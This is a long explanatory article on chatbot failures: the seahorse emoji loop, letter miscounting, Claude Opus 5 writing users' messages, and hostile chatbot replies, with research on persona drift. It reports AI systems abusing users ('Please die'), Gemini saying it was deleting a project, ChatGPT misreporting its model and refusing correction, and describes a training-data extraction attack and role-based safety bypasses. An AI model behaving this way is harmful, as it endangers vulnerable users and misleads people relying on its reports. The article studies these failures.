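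No sequence of tokens can produce a seahorse emoji, because Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code, has no code for one. Spicker blames a missing token, but this can't be quite right for tokenizers that include single bytes, since those bytes can be combined to form any character that has a code.

The fish then becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token. That text now presents a fish as a seahorse, so a correction is a likely continuation. The correction leads to another phrase such as "the real one is", which should be followed by the same missing emoji, and the model prints another animal. According to Spicker, the growing list of wrong answers steers the model away from each one in turn, until it falls into a cycle or gives up.

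Know Your Meme also reports a rival theory from a blogger, Jasper Hajonides van der Meulen, who similarly attributes the corrections to how often people correct themselves in the training data. But the blogger attributes the first wrong emoji to the tokenizer, which supposedly splits "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse" and so steers the model towards sea life. Splitting alone can't explain the failure, and the lack of a seahorse emoji must play a part, because a tokenizer may also split "hedgehog", which has a real emoji for models to print.

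### What the logit lens can show

Vogel's evidence comes from a tool called the logit lens. Normally, a model calculates scores, called logits, for the tokens in its vocabulary only after the last layer. The logit lens calculates them after every layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 post that introduced the method, found that the earliest layers sometimes give nonsense, that a "pretty good guess" forms somewhere in the middle, and that later layers refine it.

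In the example above, the lens would rank "seahorse" first at the middle layer, with a score of 3.5. The fish overtakes it only when the "emoji" part of the state grows. This reading suggests that the model has the right animal but loses it at the output, rather than confusing seahorses with fish. According to Spicker, Vogel found this pattern, in which the late layers combined "seahorse" and "emoji" but the model then produced the wrong emoji.

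A lens reading is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows what information is present at a layer, which may not be the information the model goes on to use (*PatchLens*, 2026). Later layers can overwrite the top token, and something the model relies on may never appear near the top. Teaching material from Northeastern University has students list other explanations for any such reading and design an experiment to rule out each one. To test Vogel's account of the seahorse failure, a researcher could replace the "seahorse" part of the model's state with "horse". If the account is right, the model should then print a horse emoji and stop correcting itself.

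The lens also requires access to a model's weights, so Vogel's readings must come from an open model, such as Meta's Llama 3, and apply to ChatGPT and Claude only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because the models fail in similar ways, but nobody outside the companies can check it directly.

### Why do models say yes?

The nearest-match explanation covers only what happens after ChatGPT writes "yes". An answer that began with "no" would not have needed a seahorse emoji.

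Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests two reasons why models wrongly say that a seahorse emoji exists. Many people misremember seeing one, and the models may have learned the mistake from their writing. Alternatively, people and models may both have reasonably guessed that it exists because Unicode has so many other sea animals.

People do remember a seahorse emoji, which Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) describes as a shared false memory. The article confirms that neither Unicode nor the early Japanese phone sets ever had one. Unicode declined a proposal for one in 2018. A researcher did find a small seahorse among the built-in pictures of a 1988 Toshiba word processor, where it replaced the dragon in the zodiac, but hardly anyone can be remembering that picture.

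Showing that the human mistake caused the models' mistake is harder. One test would be to train two similar models, one with the false memories in its data and one without. An easier test would compare missing emojis that many people misremember with missing emojis that few do. Know Your Meme records one relevant case, in which a user got a similar reply about a dragonfly emoji. If few people falsely remember a dragonfly emoji, this case favours the explanation that the models are making a sensible guess, but a single screenshot is very weak evidence.

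Tangermann offers a third explanation, that ChatGPT is too eager to please. This seems less likely, because a user who asks "Is there a seahorse emoji?" gives no sign of which answer they hope for. Models also don't say yes to everything. When *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six language models whether made-up concepts existed, they gave a false answer only 16.2% of the time. Some of those models were much smaller than ChatGPT, but the result suggests that something about the seahorse in particular makes "yes" so probable.

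In the same benchmark, the rate of false answers doubled to 33.4% when the question took the concept's existence for granted and asked what it meant. "Show me the seahorse emoji" may therefore be a harder test than "Is there a seahorse emoji?"

After a model has wrongly answered that a seahorse emoji exists, it can also invent details unrelated to the nearest emoji. In a long reply on the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, one model gave the seahorse's Unicode number as U+1F9AB, which is the number for the beaver. The model could have written any letters and digits there, so this is ordinary fabrication that follows from the first false answer.

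### Which chatbots get the seahorse right?

Some products answered correctly even in autumn 2025. Google's AI Mode, which runs on Gemini, told Tangermann that there is no seahorse emoji and that many people misremember one. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports correct answers from Gemini and Meta AI, both of which also had information about Vogel's blog post.

Small models can also answer correctly. SeahorseBench, a benchmark that appeared within days of the viral post, includes a run in which Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered that there was no seahorse emoji. Mistral Small, about three times its size, answered yes, printed a unicorn, and then wrote that Unicode had no seahorse. The same model can also give opposite answers. In Opper's *Type the seahorse emoji and then answer yes if you did it*, one copy of GPT-5 printed a unicorn and answered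 yes, while another wrote that it had not typed the emoji and answered no.

In March 2026, Spicker still expected the major chatbots to fail, but gave no counts for particular versions. Gemini's and Meta AI's answers suggest that more factual training can help, because a model that has learned that the emoji doesn't exist can say no without reaching the step of printing one. Spicker argues that it won't help, because the models' knowledge of the world is already correct.

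This repair works one emoji at a time. The seahorse is now famous, so a chatbot can learn about it in training or find an article through web search, but neither helps with a missing emoji that nobody has written about. Training a model to say "no" more often might also make it deny that some real emojis exist. In *PhantomBench*, the models that most often declined to answer questions about invented concepts also tended to decline questions about real ones. A better general repair would be to let the model check Unicode's official list before it answers. Spicker similarly proposes giving the model a record of its own vocabulary to consult.

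The detailed explanations of the quirk came from outsiders such as Vogel and Huang. A user reported the loop on OpenAI's forum in *Hallucinations and mind-blowing*, a thread that closed automatically after 15 hours.

Spicker compares the seahorse with "ununderstandable", a rare English word that follows the normal rules for adding "un-". Reddit users said that chatbots denied it was a word or defined it wrongly, though Spicker could not verify every report. The two cases differ because a model can write "ununderstandable" from smaller tokens, so a missing output can't explain why it gets the word wrong.

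### Why is it hard to count letters?

The other viral question is how many times a letter appears in a word, such as the r's in "strawberry". Anyone can check the answer, but a language model receives the word as tokens rather than letters. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, by Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, gives the example of "northeastern", which a tokenizer might split into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model receives a number for each of these four tokens, and the number for "he" doesn't show that the token contains an e. To count the e's, the model must have learned how each token is spelled, and then add 0, 0, 1 and 1.

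The model's own processing may make spelling harder. Feucht and colleagues found signs that the early layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3 join a word's tokens into one word-like unit, and that information about the separate tokens fades in the process. Joining them helps with meaning, since the token "astern" has nothing to do with "northeastern", but it could remove details the model needs for spelling.

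Models can still answer many of these questions because their training data includes dictionaries, spelling lessons and other text that spells words out letter by letter. A model can therefore write "s-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n", which usually gives each letter its own token, and then count the letters. A model that produces hidden reasoning can do this before it answers, and one that can run code can count the letters with a short program.

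A model may also have memorised the answer to a famous example. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* reports that most models can now count the r's in "strawberry", but asks whether they really know the answer or whether companies trained them on it to avoid embarrassment. Testing models on unfamiliar words would help to settle this, because a habit of spelling words out would still help there and a memorised answer for "strawberry" would not.

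However, a model that can repeat and spell a token may still get its length wrong, as Llama-3.1-8B did with 5,447 tokens in Tang and colleagues' tests.

### "Seventeen" and the model that answered

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video, posted on 13 September 2026 by a content creator known as Husk, in which ChatGPT's voice mode made the same kind of mistake. Husk asked how many e's there were in "seventeen", and ChatGPT said three. It then spelled out the word correctly, including all four e's, and said three again. Husk objected several times, but ChatGPT never changed its answer.

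Hidden spelling can't fully explain this. The voice model takes in and produces speech directly, as *One model talks, another one thinks* explains, so it may have even less information about spelling than a text model does. But by the second answer, the right letters were already in the conversation. The model must have miscounted them, and each "three" it had already said probably made another "three" more likely. With the seahorse, the model's mistakes led it to correct itself repeatedly. It is not clear why the mistakes here led the model to repeat its answer instead.

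ChatGPT also told Husk that it ran on GPT-6, which it called "pretty much" the smartest model available. An OpenAI employee replied to the video that voice mode was still using an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can pass a question to a more powerful one, but it did not do so in the video. Husk asked why it wouldn't do so when a user was pushing back, and the employee called this a "good point".

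OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says that GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time, and decides many times per second whether to speak, wait or call on a tool. It passes questions that need a web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work to another model, which was GPT-5.5 at the launch in July. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* says that the system's main job is to keep the sound flowing, since any delay can become an audible pause.

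This design helps explain the failure, because counting the letters in a short word looks like a quick question and the fast model is likely to answer it alone. Handing over difficult questions works only if the fast model can identify the ones it will get wrong, and it may have no sign that it has miscounted. A user's objection is one of the few signs it does get, but in the video the objection made no difference.

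OpenAI's staff had seen the problem two months earlier. The day after the launch, Gizmodo reported that GPT-Live-1 had told Husk there were two e's in "seventeen", and that it had miscounted the r's in "strawberry" for another user. An OpenAI engineer reposted Husk's video with a one-word expletive. If OpenAI then tried to fix the answer for "seventeen", the fix did not work. Text models' success with the famous "strawberry" question also did not carry over to the voice model.

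### Several models under one name

The name "ChatGPT" covers all of these models. At the launch, paying users got GPT-Live-1 by default and free users got a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. A faster or slower version of GPT-5.5 ran behind them, depending on the user's plan and chosen level of reasoning. OpenAI said that more than 150 million people a week used features such as voice and dictation. Few of them could have known which model was answering at any moment.

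The launch publicity did not make this clearer. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported that OpenAI was routing voice queries "to its best models". A listener could easily conclude that the best model answers every question, when it answers only those the voice model passes on. Landymore complains that users can't be expected to know about these hidden mechanisms, which is fair, especially since the chatbot itself gave Husk the wrong model's name.

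The video is therefore good evidence about GPT-Live-1 but almost none about GPT-6. The seahorse results need the same care because Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in Vogel's test, while Google's AI Mode and the Gemini that heise tried both answered correctly. The difference could come from the model version, the date or access to web search, and the name "Gemini" alone isn't enough to tell which.

Husk's question suggests having the voice model pass every answer a user disputes to a stronger model, which could check a letter count in "seventeen", "strawberry" or any other word, along with many other simple facts. Users would sometimes wait longer for a reply, and the method would not help those who believed the first wrong answer. The employee agreed that Husk had a point but did not promise a change.

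## Why do chatbots sometimes write the user's side of the conversation?

ChatGPT gave wrong answers about the seahorse and "seventeen", but in late July 2026 Claude Opus 5 sometimes gave no answer and wrote what looked like the rest of the user's message. Some replies began with a bare colon, as if continuing someone else's sentence. The model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests and behaviour, is dated 24 July. By the night of 27 July, people on X were sharing examples, and one of them had traced the problem to a divider made of three spaced dashes. That person guessed that Claude had treated the user's turn as unfinished, according to Austin's Nerdy Things, which published its own study soon afterwards.

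A post on 29 July brought the quirk to a larger audience. It used a different trigger, "see the below" followed by a dash. In *What Claude Saw Below*, Nicholls describes sending this prompt and variations of it several hundred times. One reply was a short biography of Nicholls's late father, a science fiction critic. Others included fragments of mathematics, a request to make a story about a duck darker, and a medical journal's rejection letter for a study that Nicholls never carried out. A participant in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* received a 28-turn conversation in which Claude wrote the parts of both a troubled user and a careful assistant.

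### Were users reading other people's chats?

The person who started that thread thought at first that Claude was showing other users' prompts. A similar leak happened in March 2023, when a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of strangers' conversations. OpenAI took the service offline to fix it.

Another prompt, a request for Claude to put something in its own words, broke off after "Dario and Amanda", presumably Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its researcher Amanda Askell. Some replies looked like private letters to them. In *Exploring the "Dario and Amanda" Prompt*, Armbruster raised a more specific fear, that Opus 5 might have leaked staff chats from 2024 and 2025, but thought it almost certain that the model had made them up. Armbruster also wondered whether Anthropic had trained the model on its own internal data.

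The possible explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| A server mixes up conversations | Strangers' text appears after any kind of message and has nothing to do with the reader's prompt |
| The model memorised real chats in training | Some passages come back word for word |
| The chat template fails to mark where the user's turn ends | The model continues any message that breaks off |
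| The model continues text as a base model would | The model continues messages that look like the start of a longer text, and does so less when it is clear that a person is talking to it |

The replies fit the prompts too closely to have come from a mix-up between servers. People got proofs when they wrote "see the math proof below" and stories when they asked for a story. Nicholls's replies included details from saved notes, which could not have come from a stranger's chat. Even text supposedly written by a user contained expressions Claude often uses, such as "load-bearing" and "genuinely".

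Memorised chats are harder to rule out, because language models do memorise some of their training text. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed this with ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They asked it to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began producing other text, some of it copied exactly from its training data, including people's contact details. The repetition seems to have made the model stop acting as the assistant it was trained to be and go back to continuing text.

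The researchers told OpenAI about the problem before publishing. Soon after publication, ChatGPT began to answer requests for endless repetition with a warning that such requests might break its rules. This blocked the known trigger but did not remove the memorised text from the model, so a different prompt might still bring it out.

Nasr and colleagues confirmed the copying by comparing ChatGPT's output with a huge collection of web text. Nobody outside Anthropic can make the same comparison with private chats, but outsiders can look for repeated passages, since a memorised text should tend to come back in the same words. In the three-dash study, Claude kept returning to a story called "The Cartographer's Confession", but it wrote a different text each time. Neither Nicholls nor the LessWrong thread reports anyone recognising a real message.

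This evidence makes it much more likely that Claude made up the replies as a whole than that it recalled them, although a few sentences could still be memorised. Claude could also write such replies without copying, because it had learned during post-training how users write.

### Could the chat template be at fault?

The chat template (the hidden markers that separate the speakers) is an obvious possible cause when a model writes in the wrong person's voice. Austin's Nerdy Things tested this with a message containing three dashes and, on the next line, "layout: post", an unfinished version of the settings often found at the top of a web page's file. Some replies began with "_id" or "_title", continuing the user's last word to form "post_id" or "post_title", the kind of names such files use.

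The template could have caused Claude's reply by failing to close the user's turn. A model that never receives the closing marker should carry on from the user's last letter, as Claude did. The blogger ruled out the template because no template could produce a reply that depended on the exact letters in the message, but this argument only rules out template text leaking into the reply.

A second test gives better evidence against the missing-marker explanation. The blogger sent "The quick brown fo", which almost any model could complete, and Claude replied in all 12 attempts that the message seemed to have been cut off. If the template had left every user's turn open, Claude should have written "x jumps over the lazy dog" at least some of the time. But when the message was three dashes and the unfinished title "The Carto", Claude continued the document. The same software handled both messages,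 so the difference must have something to do with their content.

A narrower template fault is still possible. For example, the software could treat a line of three dashes as one of its own dividers, and so mark the turns wrongly only when a message contains one. This would not easily explain "see the below", which has no such line, or the headings, which were an even stronger trigger. Anthropic could check for such a fault in minutes by looking at the exact tokens that reach the model.

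### Which inputs set it off?

To find out which marks mattered, the blogger sent a range of short inputs to Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service, and measured the length of the replies. An ordinary request to clarify an empty message is short, so a high average suggests that Claude was writing documents:

| Input | Mean length of reply in tokens |
|---|---|
| Two hash signs | 1,849 |
| Ten dashes | 1,399 |
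| Three dashes | 1,326 |
| Three underscores | 666 |
| Three equals signs | 464 |
| Three asterisks | 254 |
| Six other marks, including an ellipsis and the web code for a dividing line | 84 to 223 |
| Two dashes | 96 |
| One dash | 91 |
| "hi" | 34 |

The blogger argues that the trigger must be valid Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. In Markdown, hash signs begin a heading and three dashes draw a line across the page, while two dashes do nothing. HTML, the notation used for web pages, has its own code for the same line, but that code did not trigger the quirk.

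This rule fits the top and bottom of the table but has several exceptions. In Markdown, three asterisks draw the same line as three dashes, yet their average was only slightly above that of the harmless marks. A "greater than" sign begins a quotation and "1." begins a list, but neither had any effect. Three equals signs on their own have no special meaning, but they produced fairly long replies.

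What usually follows each mark may matter more. Three dashes open the block of settings at the top of many files, and hash signs are almost always followed by a title and text. A model trained on millions of such files would plausibly predict a document next. This would also explain why "see the below" works, since the phrase normally comes before more text, but the message ends there.

The middle of the table is not reliable enough to decide between these ideas. The blogger made only 72 calls for all these inputs, or about five for each. Replies to three dashes could be as long as 4,867 tokens, and one reply of that length raises the average of five replies by almost 1,000 tokens. Later, larger tests confirm that three dashes often produce documents, but they do not establish the order of the weaker triggers.

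### Is it really a base model?

Many users called the behaviour "base model mode". The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, was sceptical at first but then decided that the name was clearly right. It fits much of what Claude did. Claude completed words, changed speaker mid-reply and wrote in any form the prompt suggested. The person who started the LessWrong thread also found that techniques from before ChatGPT, when people prompted a model by writing the beginning of the text they wanted, worked well.

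The text itself was less like the output of a base model, which should reproduce the variety of its training data, mostly human writing. Claude's invented users wrote with Claude's habits, and its documents repeated a few themes. Among 160 early replies in the three-dash study, 14 had a word such as "cartographer" or "cartography" in the first line. When the blogger sent the unfinished title "The Cartographer of", Claude completed it 12 times out of 12 with something missing, such as "Vanished", "Unwritten" or "Forgotten" things. Claude never completed "The Cobbler of" that way in 24 attempts, and usually added the name of a place.

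These habits probably come from post-training. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, one participant suggested that Claude was drawing on the safety part of its post-training, because they kept getting conversations about mental illness, flattery and attempts to break the model's rules. Another replied that people were more likely to post the disturbing examples. The first participant had also nearly always asked for a "transcript", which may have led to more conversations of that kind.

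The trigger clearly affected the results. Bare dashes mostly produced stories, reports and technical documents, while "see the below" on Anthropic's website produced many messages from imaginary users. Nicholls's replies also drew on saved notes about research into delusions, so it is not surprising that delusions came up so often. The prompt, the notes or the training always influences what the model writes, so these replies are weak evidence of what it would produce without any influence.

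A fairer description is that Claude was continuing text using everything it had learned, including how Claude writes, but without keeping to its role as the assistant. Testing this properly would require the base version of Opus 5, which Anthropic has not released. Researchers could run a similar test on an open model whose developer has published both the base and post-trained versions. If three dashes led both versions to write about the same themes, post-training would not be their cause.

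It is also unclear why this happened to Opus 5 in particular. Nicholls found the quirk mainly in Opus 5 and the earlier Opus 4.8, and other users reported it in Fable 5. Other companies also build their chatbots from base models, so starting from a base model can't by itself explain why these models so easily begin writing the user's side.

### Losing track of who is speaking

Claude also made the opposite mistake of treating its own writing as the user's. In one run of the three-dash study, it invented a user who was learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother. The invented message broke off at "Am I". Claude then produced a marker that normally opens its hidden reasoning, and reasoned that the user's message had been cut off and would probably have ended "Am I being ridiculous?" It then gave the imaginary user sensible advice about the dough.

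The cause may be the same as in the seahorse loop, where the model's own output became part of the text it continued. Once Claude has written something that looks like a user's message, the most likely continuation is an assistant's reply. The template still marks the whole passage as Claude's turn, but that marker is far back, and everything since looks like a new conversation.

Nicholls saw a related pattern in some of the most alarming replies, which ended by switching to a supposed user who claimed the earlier text as part of a novel and asked for Claude's opinion. Claude later insisted that the user had written the strange text, which fits this pattern. The model's only record of who had produced each sentence was the markers it was already ignoring.

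Austin's Nerdy Things found misplaced markers in only about 1% of the replies. In one of these runs, Claude also failed to end its own turn when its answer was complete. With hidden reasoning switched off, it reasoned in the visible reply and had drafted a suitable two-sentence answer within 1,488 characters. It then repeatedly announced that it had finished, writing "Done." alone on 27 lines, "Final." on 23 and "Answer." on 22. After more than 5,000 characters, it wrote that it was stuck in a loop and gave the answer it had drafted near the beginning.

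### The system prompt that stopped it

The most useful part of the study concerns the system prompt. The blogger sent three dashes directly to Anthropic's developer interface under several conditions and counted how many replies were documents:

| Condition | Replies that were documents |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| No system prompt, with hidden reasoning | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", without hidden reasoning | 9 of 12 |
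| "You are a helpful assistant.", with hidden reasoning | 1 of 12 |
| A prompt that describes a chat with a user | 0 of 24 |

The last prompt described Claude as an AI assistant chatting with a user through a messaging interface. In all 24 attempts with this prompt, Claude asked what the user had meant. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" gives Claude a role but does not mention a conversation, and on its own it made no clear difference.

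These results support the text-continuation explanation. If Claude can read the three dashes as either the start of a document or an empty message from a person, a sentence about a person should make the second reading more likely. The results also count against a template fault that occurs only when the system prompt is missing, because adding the short prompt should then have been enough to prevent the failure.

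Hidden reasoning helped only when combined with a system prompt. The blogger suggests that reasoning lets the model check whether it has received a message, but only if something has already established that messages are expected. An earlier test on Bedrock does not quite fit this explanation, because the highest reasoning setting cut the average reply from 2,794 tokens to 209 without a system prompt. That test had only four calls per condition and used maximum reasoning, while the later one let the model decide how much to reason.

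The counts are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Nine documents in 12 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 91%. But if hidden reasoning had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as the fall from nine to one only about three times in 1,000. However, the blogger ran at least 13 experiments that day, and the more comparisons a study includes, the more likely it is that one of them shows a large effect by chance. The experiment should be repeated with more calls before anyone relies on the result.

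One blogger did the study in a few hours, and Claude Opus 5, the model under test, ran the experiments and drafted the analysis. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-sol, reviewed the findings, recalculated the statistics and rejected two claims. The raw replies are published, so other people can check the findings too. The interpretations deserve less trust than the counts of reply length because they depend on judgement. The counts may also have small gaps, since Anthropic's filters withheld 10.7% of the replies on its own interface, nearly all of them in conditions that tended to produce documents.

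Anyone who repeats the test also needs to turn hidden reasoning on or off explicitly, because the newest Claude models reason by default. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its later models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes an outside company that labelled some of its security test runs "without thinking" but hadn't turned reasoning off. The same oversight could explain some of the conflicting reports about the dashes.

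### Are ordinary chatbots safe from it?

The blogger concluded from these results that the quirk affects only developers who use the model without proper instructions, and told readers, "Your chatbot is fine." But participants in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* got the strange replies on claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, and Nicholls collected hundreds in the ordinary app. Anthropic's website uses a system prompt, so having one is evidently not enough to prevent these replies.

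The two findings are compatible because they come from different tests. The blogger's 24 successful attempts all used three bare dashes and the same system prompt. The people on claude.ai mostly wrote "see the below" and a dash. That message contains words, but they refer to text that should follow. Telling the model that it is chatting with a user may help it recognise three dashes as an empty message, but do much less to stop it from supplying the missing text.

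The website's longer system prompt may matter too. It surrounds the user's few words with a lot of other text, sometimes including notes saved by the memory feature, which gives the model plenty to continue from. But many people could produce the quirk only with memory switched off, so the notes can't be necessary, and for some users they may have prevented it. Memory made no difference in Nicholls's own user account, and Nicholls could not work out why.

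An experiment that sent both triggers with each system prompt, including the one Anthropic uses on its website, would answer most of this. Until someone runs it, the study supports narrower advice. Developers who build on the model should tell it that it is in a conversation with a user, and they should not assume that "You are a helpful assistant" has the same effect. Their software could also catch messages that contain no letters or numbers and ask the user to try again. This would take very little work and would handle stray dashes, but it would not catch "see the below".

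### What did Anthropic do?

Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on the case. Nicholls noted in August that the company had not commented. The 1 September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does not mention the case in its summary or section headings. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a detailed outside review of the card, does not list the case among the card's main findings about the model's behaviour.

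The closest thing to a response is Anthropic's general remark that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs", which means to act as if it had received something that nobody sent. That would include an invented user message, but also an invented file or search result. The improvement may be unrelated to the reports from July.

Some users believed Anthropic had fixed the quirk without announcing it. One participant in the LessWrong thread wrote that the prompt had worked on claude.ai and then stopped. When Nicholls could no longer trigger the quirk reliably in Opus 5, it still worked better in the older Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had blocked the phrase across its website, both models should have stopped responding to it. A change to the instructions or settings for Opus 5 alone would better explain the difference.

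Other reports make it harder to tell whether there was a repair at all. Another participant compared several accounts on the same plan, all in incognito mode, and found that some seemed unable to produce the behaviour. This could be a gradual repair, since companies often introduce a change to some accounts before others. It could also be an unrelated difference in how the servers handled those accounts.

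Anyone could run a cleaner test by sending Opus 5 the same three dashes again through the developer interface, where the user controls the system prompt and can leave it out. If Opus 5 still returns documents about as often as it did in July, Anthropic probably changed only its website. If it no longer does, Anthropic more likely changed the model or the software that runs it for everyone.

Users also disagreed about whether Anthropic should fix the behaviour. One person in the thread wanted it fixed because people could use it to get around the model's safety rules. Austin's Nerdy Things argued that the safety training was still working, but based this on two replies. Nicholls reports that when Claude appeared as itself in the invented conversations, it never agreed to dangerous requests, but that it also wrote disturbing scenes it would normally avoid. thezvi thought Anthropic should leave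 the behaviour alone, except where it allowed dangerous misuse, so that people could use it to study the model.

The same writer complained that Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed the behaviour entirely. A likely reason is that in the company's automated audits, one AI model plays the user and another judges the result, and a model playing a user will normally write complete messages. According to the outside review of the September card, Anthropic's list of gaps in these audits includes very long tasks, impossible tasks and differences between languages. It does not include empty or broken-off messages, which people often send by accident.

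Because Anthropic said nothing, outsiders also had to work out whether the replies contained other users' chats. The evidence that they did not is strong but indirect, and people who saw what looked like a stranger's confession had to look for that evidence on forums and blogs. Anthropic could have compared the published replies with its own records and told users whether any came from real chats.

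## Why do some conversations turn hostile or despairing?

Claude Opus 5 wrote in the voices of people who did not exist, but in four earlier cases a chatbot wrote as itself and became hostile toward the user or itself.

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023. In long chats it gave odd, highly personal replies and called itself Sydney, an early code name for the product. TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails* mentions a two-hour chat with Kevin Roose of the New York Times. A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge* that chats of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies outside its "designed tone". The company then limited each chat to five turns, each consisting of a question and its reply.

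By February 2024, Microsoft's chatbot was called Copilot. One user told it that they had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), that emojis would cause them extreme pain and that three would kill them. According to *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024), Copilot used an emoji, apologised for the accident, used emojis three more times and then wrote, "I don't care if you live or die." When Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked about suicide, Copilot first encouraged Fraser to live, then suggested that Fraser might have nothing to live for, and ended with a devil emoji. Microsoft strengthened its filters and blamed prompts that users had "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". Fraser denied doing anything sneaky.

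In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes the reply, which began "This is for you, human", called the student a burden on society and ended "Please die. Please." Google, quoted in Windows Central's *You are a stain on the universe. Please die*, described the reply as one of the "non-sensical responses" that language models sometimes give. It said the reply broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones.

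In summer 2025, Gemini berated itself while helping people program. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* quotes a June message that began "I quit" and said Gemini was deleting the whole project. In another case, Gemini failed to fix a bug and called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually all possible and impossible universes. It then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times, by PC Gamer's count. On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product manager, called this "an annoying infinite looping bug".

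### The assistant as a character

Even after post-training, a model can write as characters other than the assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and an oracle. They used five system prompts per role and the same 240 questions throughout, which gave 1,200 answers for each role. Another model removed the answers that did not fit the role. The researchers then averaged the model's internal state over each role's remaining answers, which produced one long list of numbers per role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. They subtracted the average of the roles from the assistant's average to get a direction, which they named the Assistant Axis. The more strongly a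 state points along this direction, the more it resembles the assistant's. Roles such as consultant and reviewer score high, while roles such as ghost and bard score low.

To test whether this axis affects how the models behave, the researchers also pushed the models' internal states along it. When Qwen was asked its name while playing a debugger, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers pushed its internal state away from the assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

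The experiment most relevant to Sydney used ordinary conversation instead of pushing. An AI model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, lasting up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their assistant persona when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. All three models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three other models played the user. In one case study, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

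The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Drift therefore did not simply build up over time, and a run of practical questions could bring a model back. In another case study, Qwen was playing a criminal information broker, and requests for explanations gradually returned it to the assistant's normal range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

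A model can drift far from the assistant role without becoming hostile. Drift makes a hostile reply possible, but the hostility has to come from the conversation. In Qwen, roles such as angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep the models from moving away from the assistant end of the axis. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum score on the axis and raises any internal state that falls below it to that minimum. If the minimum is 5, the software adds 3 to a state that scores 2 and doesn't change one that scores 6. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to get around safety training, with no loss on four tests of ability. The researchers used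 those same tests to help choose the best settings, so the result on new prompts could be somewhat worse. The three models in the study are also smaller than leading commercial ones and did no hidden reasoning. Real users may also behave differently from the simulated ones.

### Does a long chat weaken the character?

Microsoft blamed long conversations, and some evidence supports this. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier research in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds. The proposed reason is that the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text, so the model gives it less weight. However, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), that result came from Llama 2 70B talking to itself, which is very different from a person using a search engine.

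In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used real coding sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. They copied that session at 12 points, asked each copy unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copies so that the questions could not affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored how much each answer sounded like the usual assistant, from 0 to 3.

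After the real session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler. The gap often appeared at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had similar effects. The text's content therefore mattered more than its length, which agrees with the finding about the latest message in *The Assistant Axis*. A short reminder of the assistant's role restored the usual manner in nearly every model tested, although control messages suggested that other interruptions might also work.

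Coding caused drift in this study but kept models in character for Lu and colleagues. Lu and colleagues, however, looked at the model while it was helping with code, whereas the questions here were personal ones, asked afterwards. The drift was also mild, and nothing in the study resembles "Please die." A typical low score went to a model that named Python as its favourite language instead of replying that it had no preferences.

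### After one broken promise

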